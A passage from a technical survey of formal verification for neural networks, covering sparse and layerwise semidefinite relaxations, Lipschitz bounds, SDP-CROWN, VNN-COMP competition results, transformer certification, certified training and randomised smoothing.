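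### Splitting the matrix along the layers

Each layer's constraints involve only that layer and the one before it. If no constraint links distant neurons, the nonzero entries of the certificate's matrix form overlapping blocks along the diagonal, plus one row and column for the constant 1. Chordal decomposition replaces the condition on the whole matrix with one condition per block.

A small example shows why this can be exact. The matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, m, 1) and (0, 1, 1) has no negative eigenvalue exactly when m ≥ 2. It is the sum of a block on the first two rows and columns, with rows (1, 1) and (1, s), and a block on the last two, with rows (m − s, 1) and (1, 1). The first block has no negative eigenvalue when s ≥ 1, and the second has none when m − s ≥ 1. Some s satisfies both conditions exactly when m ≥ 2, so testing the blocks separately gives the same answer as testing the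 whole matrix. This works for any matrix whose pattern of nonzero entries is chordal. The pattern can be drawn as a graph with a node for each row and an edge for each nonzero entry off the diagonal. It is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has a shortcut, an edge between two nodes that aren't neighbours in the cycle.

*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) applied this to DeepSDP. Properties that link the network's input to its output, such as ‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖, put nonzero entries in the corners of the matrix, which creates a long cycle without shortcuts. Xue and colleagues add the shortcuts by treating the last layer as linked to every other layer. Each block then holds two adjacent layers, the last layer and the constant. They prove that the resulting program, Chordal-DeepSDP, gives the same answer as DeepSDP. A second version,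 Chordal-DeepSDP-2, splits each block again. Its certificates are valid, and they were no looser in the paper's tests, but Xue and colleagues have not proved that they are never looser.

The equivalence applies to DeepSDP without pairwise constraints between neurons in distant layers. Such constraints fill in the zeros that the split depends on, so the method loses the extra tightness that Fazlyab and colleagues sometimes gained from them. Constraints between adjacent layers leave those zeros in place, and Xue and colleagues needed some of them. In one test, they got no certificate from the basic ReLU constraints until they added interval bounds on the neurons.

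The deep test networks are chains of copies of one network, trained to predict the state of a cart-pole 0.05 seconds ahead, with each copy's output fed into the next. Each copy adds four hidden layers of 40 neurons. On a server with 80 cores and 692 GB of memory, Chordal-DeepSDP-2 handled 30 copies, or 4,800 neurons in 120 layers. Plain DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory at three copies, or 480 neurons.

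That failure was probably due more to the formulation than to DeepSDP itself. Xue and colleagues were surprised to find that restating plain DeepSDP in its dual form often made it more than ten times faster. It was then more than three times faster than Chordal-DeepSDP on the 40-neuron layers, and faster than Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on the shallower networks. The original form was probably slow because the solver treated every entry of the matrix as a separate constraint. A matrix with 485 rows has 117,855 distinct entries, and a table with that many rows and columns takes 111 GB. In the dual form, the table has one row per multiplier, a few thousand at most. Some of the apparent gain from splitting therefore came from avoiding a poor formulation, although Chordal-DeepSDP-2 still scaled best with depth.

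Splitting the matrix helps little when layers are wide, because each block covers at least two adjacent layers. With 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, the matrix has 425 rows and the largest block has 129. With the same inputs and two layers of 192 neurons, the matrix is the same size, but the largest block has 385 rows.

The blocks also allow stronger multipliers. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses polynomial multipliers, each in the variables of two adjacent layers only. With constant multipliers, the bounds are as tight as DeepSDP's and the program scales better with depth. With second-order multipliers on a ReLU network of eight layers with eight neurons each, the bounds were close to the true output range, but the program scaled worse than DeepSDP. The paper also bounds the output of a sigmoid network with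 ten layers of 50 neurons, using a four-core computer with 16 GB of memory. The random network's output was nearly constant, which made tight bounds easier to obtain, and the only comparison was with interval arithmetic.

### Layerwise programs for classifiers

Splitting also works in the other problem of the dual pair, where the unknown is the matrix P of products between neuron values. Batten and colleagues replace P with one smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers and require neighbouring matrices to agree where they overlap. If no small matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the missing entries of P can be filled in so that P has none either, so the split does not loosen the bound. They also add chords as linear cuts, which make the bound tighter than the original.

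Lan and colleagues add products of valid linear inequalities, such as the constraint (y₁ − z₁)(y₂ − z₂) ≥ 0 in the two-neuron box example. A program can include only some of these products because there are so many.

Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (*Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, 2026) re-ran these methods alongside their own on a machine with 64 cores and 264 GB of memory. They used two fully connected MNIST networks, 9×100 and 9×200 (layers × neurons per layer), and a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified and the average time per image for all classes together.

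| Network | Original SDP | Layerwise (Batten) | Layerwise with 10% of products (Lan) | One program for all classes (Boyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 6,717 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 25 of 96, 5,896 s |
| 9×200 | 48,817 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 71 of 100, 5,054 s |
| CIFAR-100 | solver failed | 72,136 s | 92,776 s | 121 of 139, 2,091 s |

The entries without counts come from 30 images for the original SDP and from a single image for the layerwise methods on CIFAR-100. On the 9×200 network, the layerwise program was 54 times faster than the original. Part of that speedup comes from removing inactive neurons, which the original program keeps. Boyer and colleagues credit the products with raising the number of certified images, but at 10% the counts in their table are the same with and without them, and the programs with products took 7 to 13 times longer.

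Their own method addresses a cost that splitting leaves untouched. A proof of robustness normally needs one program per wrong class, which means 9 for MNIST and 99 for CIFAR-100. They introduce a variable β_j for each wrong class j and minimise

(score of the right class) − Σ β_j (score of class j), with Σ β_j = 1 and β_j² = β_j.

The last condition forces each β_j to be 0 or 1, so the minimum is the smallest margin of the right class over any wrong class. If it is nonnegative, no wrong class can score higher than the right one. Because the condition is quadratic, it fits into a semidefinite relaxation, where the last small matrix also holds the products of β with the neurons of the last two hidden layers.

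They also remove neurons that are always active. Substituting such a neuron's weighted sum into the next layer creates products between non-adjacent layers, which no small matrix contains. They replace those products with linear bounds computed from the neurons' intervals. This weakens the certificate but cuts the time by more than 60% when there are at least 1.5 active neurons for each unstable one. To recover tightness, they include all the products of Lan's type on the 9×100 and CIFAR-100 networks, and 60% of them on 9×200.

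The combination helps mainly when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100 it was about 35 times faster than the layerwise method. On the two MNIST networks the layerwise method was 6 to 11 times faster, and it also certified more images on the 9×100 network. The CIFAR-100 result is a modest test of robustness because the network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly and the perturbation was only 0.001, about a quarter of one step on a pixel's 256-level brightness scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

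A semidefinite program can also serve as the bounding step in branch and bound, as in Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio's 2023 method. Boyer and colleagues propose doing this with their all-class program but have not yet tried it. Deeper branches have more stable neurons, so pruning those neurons would make the program smaller at each level.

### Lipschitz certificates one layer at a time

The matrix in LipSDP has the same banded pattern, and there the layers can be eliminated one after another. Let Δx be the change in a layer's input between two runs, and measure its size by ΔxᵀXΔx, starting from X = I. Put the multipliers for the layer's neurons on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. The slope constraints then give

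ΔxᵀXΔx ≥ ΔyᵀX′Δy, where X′ = Λ − ¼ΛWX⁻¹WᵀΛ.

The difference between the two sides is the sum of a square and ΔyᵀΛ(WΔx − Δy), which is nonnegative because of the slope constraints. X′ is then the starting matrix for the next layer. At the output, the squared Lipschitz constant is at most the largest ratio of ‖WΔy‖² to ΔyᵀXΔy.

In the earlier two-input example, whose true constant is 2, the first weight matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 2, and the multipliers 2 and ½ give X′ with diagonal entries 1 and ¼. The last weight matrix has entries 2 and 1. Dividing their squares by the matching entries of X′ gives 4 in both cases, so the bound is √4 = 2. The product of the layer norms replaces X′ with the single number ¼ and gives a bound of 4. Using one multiplier for the whole layer gives 2.5 at best.

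ECLipsE, which Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, works through the network layer by layer and chooses each layer's multipliers with a small semidefinite program. Its faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer, given by a closed formula. The elimination is exact for fixed multipliers, so any loss comes from choosing them in order, before their effect on later layers is known. The number of semidefinite programs grows in proportion to depth, but the size of each still grows with the layer's width.

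### Replacing the matrix condition with an eigenvalue

SDP-FO, the solver of Dathathri and colleagues, removes the matrix condition altogether. It directly minimises the right-hand side of the formula that repairs an approximate solution,

c·f(x) ≤ d + R²·max(0, λ),

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue and R² is as before. Every step yields a valid bound.

The one-neuron example that proves y ≤ 1 shows how the formula corrects a bad guess. With the correct multipliers but d = 0.9, which is too low to be a true bound, the largest eigenvalue is 0.037. Since R² = 3, the formula gives y ≤ 1.012, which is true and only 1.2% too high.

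Dathathri and colleagues first use CROWN's intervals to rescale every neuron to [−1, 1], which keeps R² no larger than the number of rows. Each iteration then needs the eigenvector for λ, which determines the direction in which to change the multipliers. The Lanczos method finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards, because the matrix combines neurons only through the network's weights. The program never stores the matrix, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

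An iteration took 0.2 seconds on a large convolutional network. But Lanczos can underestimate λ, which could make the bound false, so Dathathri and colleagues compute λ exactly for the final certificate. This took five minutes. It also requires holding the whole matrix in memory, about 3 GB for their largest network, so memory again limits the method on larger networks.

The gradient steps cost little tightness on small networks, as the box experiments showed.

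### Storing a thin factor of the matrix

Low-rank methods reduce the number of unknowns in the matrix P. Burer and Monteiro proposed writing P = UUᵀ, where U has as many rows as P but only r columns. UUᵀ never has a negative eigenvalue, so the constraint that P is positive semidefinite holds automatically. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) applies this method to MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For these networks, P has 985 rows and 485,605 distinct entries, while U with ten columns has 9,850 entries.

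In exchange, the problem is no longer convex. A solver may stop at a local optimum that isn't global, and then the value it reports is not a proven bound. Chiu and Zhang therefore insert the multipliers that the solver returns along with U into the eigenvalue formula that SDP-FO uses, which gives a valid bound whatever the quality of U. If the eigenvalue correction is negligible, U was optimal. If not, they use the eigenvector to add a column to U so that the solver can improve the solution, and repeat the procedure with r + 1.

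Ten columns were enough to reduce the gap to about 10⁻⁸ in every case tried. A guarantee for every problem would need on the order of √n columns for n neurons. It also requires that no neuron's input is exactly zero at the solution, because otherwise the multipliers might not be unique.

On an Apple laptop, the basic version took 20 to 30 seconds per image. A version that first tightened the neurons' intervals with linear programs took 38 to 218 seconds. On an adversarially trained network at ρ = 1, this second version certified 762 of 1,000 images, and attacks showed that at most 774 could be certified. Chiu and Zhang say the method takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as the best LP relaxation. The method has not scaled much further. In the Euclidean comparison it finished only on the smallest network, and Chiu and colleagues say its running time is cubic in the number of neurons.

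Zhang, Papalia and colleagues applied the same factorisation, with only two columns, to the doubly non-negative relaxation, which requires every entry of P to be non-negative. The relaxation was almost always exact in their tests on small networks, and the solver found its true optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on network size.

Proving that the solution U was optimal was harder than finding it. Many of the new constraints are active at once, so many different sets of multipliers are consistent with the same U, and the set the solver returns may fail to certify an optimal solution. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues therefore search all the consistent sets for the one that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the associated matrix, which must be nonnegative to prove optimality. The search never certified a wrong solution, but it is a semidefinite program as large as the one the factorisation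 was meant to avoid. They point out that the search can stop at the first set that works, and leave a scalable version to future work.

Their timing results cover only the search for U, on toy networks with all weights equal to 1 and a single point as the input set. The factorised solver was slower than the standard one on the smallest networks, but its time grew much more slowly with network size. The speed-up applies only to finding the bound until the certificate needed to prove it also scales.

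### Adding one multiplier per layer to linear bound propagation

SDP-CROWN keeps the bounds linear and uses a quadratic constraint only to calculate the offset. For a layer of ReLUs whose inputs lie in a ball, ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ρ, linear bound propagation supplies a vector of slopes g, and SDP-CROWN looks for a small offset h such that c·max(0, x) ≤ g·x + h throughout the ball.

Write each input as x_i = u_i − v_i, where u_i = max(0, x_i) is the neuron's output and v_i = max(0, −x_i). One of the two is always zero, so x_i² = u_i² + v_i². The quantity to bound is

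c·max(0, x) − g·x = Σ[(c_i − g_i)u_i + g_i v_i].

Now apply the S-procedure with a single multiplier λ/2, where λ > 0. The expression ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖² is nonnegative in the ball, so adding λ/2 times it can only increase the right-hand side. Collecting terms gives

c·max(0, x) − g·x ≤ (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + Σ[a_i u_i − (λ/2)u_i² + b_i v_i − (λ/2)v_i²],

with a_i = c_i − g_i + λx̂_i and b_i = g_i − λx̂_i. For u ≥ 0, the expression au − (λ/2)u² is at most a²/(2λ) if a is positive and at most zero otherwise. Since u_i or v_i is zero for every i, each bracket contributes only the larger of its two maxima:

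h = (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + (1/2λ) Σ max(a_i, b_i, 0)².

Chiu and colleagues prove this as their main theorem, stating it for lower bounds and deriving it from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation. Every positive λ gives a valid offset, so the verifier can tune λ by gradient steps together with the slopes. It needs one extra number per layer, whereas a semidefinite program needs on the order of n² for a layer of n neurons.

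For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives h = ρ times the Euclidean length of the vector with entries max(c_i − g_i, g_i, 0). The chords give ρ times the sum of those entries. In the earlier example with 100 neurons, every entry is ½, which gives the two offsets found there.

A box offers no such gain. Each input has its own constraint and multiplier, so the calculation splits into one-neuron problems, which the chords already solve exactly. Enclosing the box in a ball doesn't help either, because the ball around [−1, 1]ⁿ has radius √n and the formula then gives √n · √n/2 = n/2, the same as the chords. Linear methods are loose on boxes because the weights correlate the neurons, as in the two-neuron example, and an offset for one layer at a time doesn't capture that correlation.

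The SDP-CROWN offset can be looser than the chord's. For one neuron with its input in [−1, 3], a ball with centre 1 and radius 2, and the chord's slope of 0.75, the best λ is ¼. This gives an offset of 0.875, which is 0.125 looser than the chord's 0.75. The basic semidefinite program lost the same amount on this neuron. Taking the smaller of the two offsets would always be valid. On average over the three networks where Chiu and colleagues measured it, the SDP-CROWN offset was tighter than α-CROWN's.

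Deeper layers also need a ball. Because ReLUs never increase distances, one valid ball is centred on the layer's input in the unperturbed run and has radius ρ times the product of the preceding layers' spectral norms. These balls stay small only if the norms are small, which may be one reason the method did well on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

SDP-CROWN doesn't match the full semidefinite program on a whole network, as the Euclidean comparison on the MNIST MLP showed, but it took only 2.5 seconds per image there.

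### Reach, time and tightness

The last column of the table compares each bound with the one from the original semidefinite program, which has no constraints between distant layers. Times are per image unless noted otherwise.

| Method | Largest network tested | Hardware | Time | Tightness of the full SDP kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDP, in the tests by Boyer and colleagues | 9×200, MNIST | 64 cores, 264 GB | 13.6 h | – |
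| Chordal-DeepSDP-2 | 4,800 neurons in 120 layers | 80 cores, 692 GB | plotted only | yes in tests, not proved |
| Sparse polynomial multipliers | 500 sigmoid neurons in 10 layers | 4 cores, 16 GB | not given | yes; tighter with second-order multipliers |
| Layerwise SDP with chords | 9×200, MNIST | 64 cores, 264 GB | 15 min | yes, and tighter |
| Layerwise SDP with chords and products | 9×200, MNIST | 64 cores, 264 GB | 3.4 h | yes, and tighter |
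| One program for all classes | 9×200, MNIST | 64 cores, 264 GB | 1.4 h | no guarantee: pruning loosens it, products tighten it |
| SDP-FO | about 20,000 neurons | one P100 graphics card | up to 3 h per instance | nearly, on small networks |
| Low-rank factorisation | 200 hidden neurons | laptop | 20 to 218 s | yes, when the eigenvalue check succeeds |
| Doubly non-negative, two columns | toy networks | not given | plotted only | tighter, when certified |
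| SDP-CROWN | 65,546 neurons | one V100 graphics card | 73 s | no |

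## How large are the systems that any certificate can reach today?

Linear methods can handle networks with many more neurons than quadratic methods can. The largest network that a quadratic constraint has helped verify has about 65,000 neurons, and SDP-CROWN used the constraint there only to tighten offsets in linear bound propagation. Linear methods have proved properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs. The standard semidefinite program for VGG-16 would need a matrix with 13.7 million rows, which would take 1.5 petabytes to store densely. A verifier that can process a network may still prove little about it.

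### The yearly competition

VNN-COMP is the best record of what verifiers can do. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. In 2025, it finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it finished ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. None of the seven tools of 2025 or the thirteen of 2026 describes using a semidefinite program. The entrants rely on linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, linear and mixed-integer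 programming, or sampling.

Vibecheck, which combines familiar methods, proved 1,947 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, and without it the share is 91%. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. The last column gives the number of proofs by SuperSimple, a baseline that runs CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. A dash means that the organisers list no result for it.

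| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Proved without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a learned controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 | – |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 161 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | – |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | – |
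| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | – |

Size is a poor predictor of how hard these networks are to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network, but left 77 of 200 properties undecided on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes. Small enough changes leave most neurons stable, so the verifier may have had few neurons to relax.

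The proposers also chose which instances to include. They trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN and then removed the images whose properties plain CROWN could prove, which partly explains the zero in the last column. Across the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN, and found counterexamples to 1,007 others. It gives no verdict when it finds no counterexample and its bounds are too loose for a proof. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, however, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

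Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. However, the benchmark is unlikely to reveal false proofs, because its proposers had already removed the images for which they found counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are therefore the safer figure. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Quadratic certificates already allow this, since checking one takes only the multipliers and one eigenvalue computation.

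### Fewer branches and more memory

Branch and bound fails when it runs out of time before closing every branch. This happens partly because verifiers usually compute the hidden neurons' intervals once, at the start, and reuse them in every branch, since recomputing them is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the conditions that splitting adds to tighten these intervals with little computation.

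Suppose the inputs lie in [−1, 1]² and a branch adds the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be at least 0, so the verifier evaluates its stored linear bounds again on the smaller box [0, 1]². If a hidden neuron's lower bound is x₁ + 2x₂, the bound's minimum rises from −3 to 0.

A second version uses the condition itself, not just the smaller box. Like β-CROWN, it adds the term β(1 − x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0, which is never positive in this branch. With β = 2 the lower bound becomes 2 − x₁, and its minimum over the original box is 1, the exact answer, attained at (1, 0).

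For a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per branch, while evaluating the stored bounds again takes 0.3 seconds. Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer branches. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* lists a reduction of this size on a controller stability benchmark, from 142 million branches to 5.3 million. The running time fell by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds, and both versions proved the same 40 properties. A 27-fold reduction saves fewer than five levels of two-way splits, so a few more unstable neurons can cancel this saving.

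Memory is the other limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split bound propagation across two 48 GB graphics cards, using two techniques used to train large models.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and CROWN's coefficient matrices between the cards. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs and more than a billion weights, it halved the peak memory per card, from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured only memory in this experiment and report no proved property for the network. On deeper networks the method falls back on interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, which loosens the bounds. With layers of 256 neurons, the bounds on a two-layer network matched those from a single card, but they differed by up to 5.6 on one four-layer network and by up to 792 on a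 six-layer network. These bounds are valid, but an error in the hundreds would be much larger than the score differences that usually decide a classification.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, stores a slice of each weight matrix on each card and assembles one matrix at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single card and cuts peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. The only proof reported with this technique is for a CIFAR-100 classifier with about 95 MB of weights. A single card proved the same property with slightly less memory, and neither run needed to split any neurons.

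Splitting the weights helped little there because they didn't take up most of the memory. During branch and bound, α-CROWN stores separate slopes for every neuron in every branch. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to distribute the slopes.

### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind language models, is harder to bound than a plain ReLU network of the same size. Its attention layers score pairs of tokens (pieces of text) by multiplying a query vector from one token by a key vector from another, and both vectors depend on the input. If the query and the key are both x, with x in [−1, 1], their product lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats them as separate quantities must allow products as low as −1. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and most methods also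 lose the constraint that these weights add up to 1.

The competition's transformers are small for image classifiers. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the proposers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark lets each pixel value change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

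*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses better relaxations to verify many instances that earlier methods could not, and its advantage grows with network depth.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a much narrower property of larger models, namely which token an attention head attends to most. It describes the set of possible values with polynomials, so a product such as x·x stays a square, and it keeps the condition that the attention weights add up to 1. The certificates are proofs for the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

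Earlier research had identified two heads in this layer, 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to repeated words. When every embedding coordinate could move by up to 0.0005, head 0.10 kept its top token on all 60 prompts and head 0.1 on only one. Head 0.10 still passed on 95% of prompts when the perturbation doubled, but it failed at four times the original size.

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. According to the same paper's calibration, moving each coordinate by 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't apply to replacing even one word with another.

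In deeper layers, the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation and estimates the error by sampling, with a safety factor. Attacks on 150 samples at three perturbation sizes found no violation, but the bound isn't strictly proven because it depends on a sampled error. No other method in the comparison, which included CROWN, certified more than 40% of cases in the second layer of GPT-2. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks found no violation in 90.9% of cases, so about half were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

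The largest language models with published weights have about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 2,800 times as many as GPT-2 medium, 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's transformers.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

One response is certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. Each training step computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent version of this method, which adds a penalty computed with interval arithmetic to training on adversarially perturbed images. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column assumes that every undecided image could be proved robust.

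| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
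| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network is more accurate on clean images but has a lower certified accuracy. It may still be more robust, since its upper limit on robust accuracy is higher and the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images. Certified training also lowers clean accuracy, which is well over 90% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training.

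The method seems to work better on small control problems. One 2026 benchmark contains neural safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, with two versions for each task, one before and one after fine-tuning. α,β-CROWN verified six of the 12 networks and found violations in the other six, as we would expect if fine-tuning repaired every certificate.

### Building the limit into the layers

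A network can also carry its certificate in its architecture. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and one ordinary run gives a certified radius. Some of these layers come directly from the matrix inequality behind LipSDP. Consider the layer

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹s, s = max(0, z), z = Wᵀx + b,

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries T_i. For two inputs that differ by Δx, write Δz, Δs and Δh for the resulting differences, and let u = T⁻¹Δs. Then

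‖Δx‖² − ‖Δh‖² = 4 Σ Δs_i(Δz_i − Δs_i)/T_i + 4uᵀ(T − WᵀW)u.

The first sum adds up the slope constraints for the ReLUs, each with multiplier 4/T_i, so it is never negative. The last term is never negative if T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. Setting T_i to the sum of the absolute entries in row i of WᵀW guarantees this for any W with no zero columns. Training can then change W freely without solving a semidefinite program. For a single neuron with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, which never changes faster than its input.

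The certificate takes almost no computation at any network size, but the restriction limits what the network can learn. The network must also separate the classes by a wide margin. The corners of a ±8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image lie 1.74 from its centre, so certifying the box requires the correct class's score to exceed every other score by 2.46. Keeping Lipschitz constants small can also reduce accuracy, as the earlier Euclidean comparison suggested.

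### Certifying a small part of the system

A third option is to leave the large model unverified and certify a small component that limits what it can do. The safeNLP benchmark proposal suggests using verified classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger language system. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions.

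Each classifier has 128 ReLUs and takes as input 30 numbers that summarise a sentence. For each sentence in the data, the proposers generate variants with the same meaning and take the smallest box that contains their summaries. The classifier must accept every point in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances and found violations in 662 of them, even though the networks had been adversarially trained on these boxes.

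A proof for one of these classifiers does not cover Sentence-BERT, the language model that converts each sentence into a vector. A new paraphrase may have a vector outside the box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some violations found there may be harmless.

The approach suits physical systems better because their inputs are already numbers with known ranges. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, and three tools settled all 186 properties within about two minutes each. The stability benchmark in the table has 275 parameters, which describe the controller, the energy function and a ReLU approximation of a drone. A proof about that network applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

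### Statistical guarantees

Randomised smoothing handles networks of any size because it treats them as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the top class has probability p > ½ under the noise, the smoothed prediction cannot change for any input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

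where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The worst case is a flat boundary between the classes. Moving towards it by a distance r lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches ½ when r = R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

The formula is a theorem, but the method has to estimate p. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same class, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Unlike a correct proof, a certificate of this kind has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs for each prediction and tends to lose accuracy as the noise grows. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 guarantees only a box in which each pixel value can change by about 5/255.

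Conformal prediction gives a still weaker guarantee. It uses sampled inputs to find a region that contains the output for a new input from the same distribution with a chosen probability. The guarantee therefore does not cover an adversary who picks the worst input. NNV and its successor n2v include conformal methods, and NNV's developers say these scale better to larger networks and inputs.

Sampling without such a guarantee can still be right most of the time. SobolBox, a competition tool, searches for the extremes of the output and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. The organisers accepted 204 such reports in 2026 and penalised the tool twice. Both penalties were on an image-generation benchmark with five inputs, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found two more counterexamples than SobolBox.

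### Will formal guarantees scale?

Some researchers see the limit as mostly an engineering problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that memory limits verification in practice. They expect progress from distributing the slopes over more cards, but diminishing returns from splitting the weights alone. Zhou and colleagues argue that their clipping can scale to large networks because it needs no external solver. Zhang, Huang and colleagues present their certificates as a way to extend certification to pretrained language models.

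Others are more cautious. Ladner and colleagues, who run the competition, write that neural network verification "remains an open problem, despite significant efforts". Kaulen calls complete verification "a major computational bottleneck" even for networks trained to be certified, and argues that better training has limited practical value if verifying the guarantees takes too much computation.

The measurements show that adding GPUs gives a verifier the memory to compute bounds on wider networks. Completing a proof remains difficult, because the number of branches can double with every unstable neuron. Better relaxations would help more than extra GPUs because they reduce the splitting a proof needs.

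Language models add a problem that faster computation can't solve, because the certified sets are boxes around embeddings. These boxes are either too small to contain another word or only loosely related to what a sentence means, whereas a box of pixel values describes small changes to an image reasonably well.
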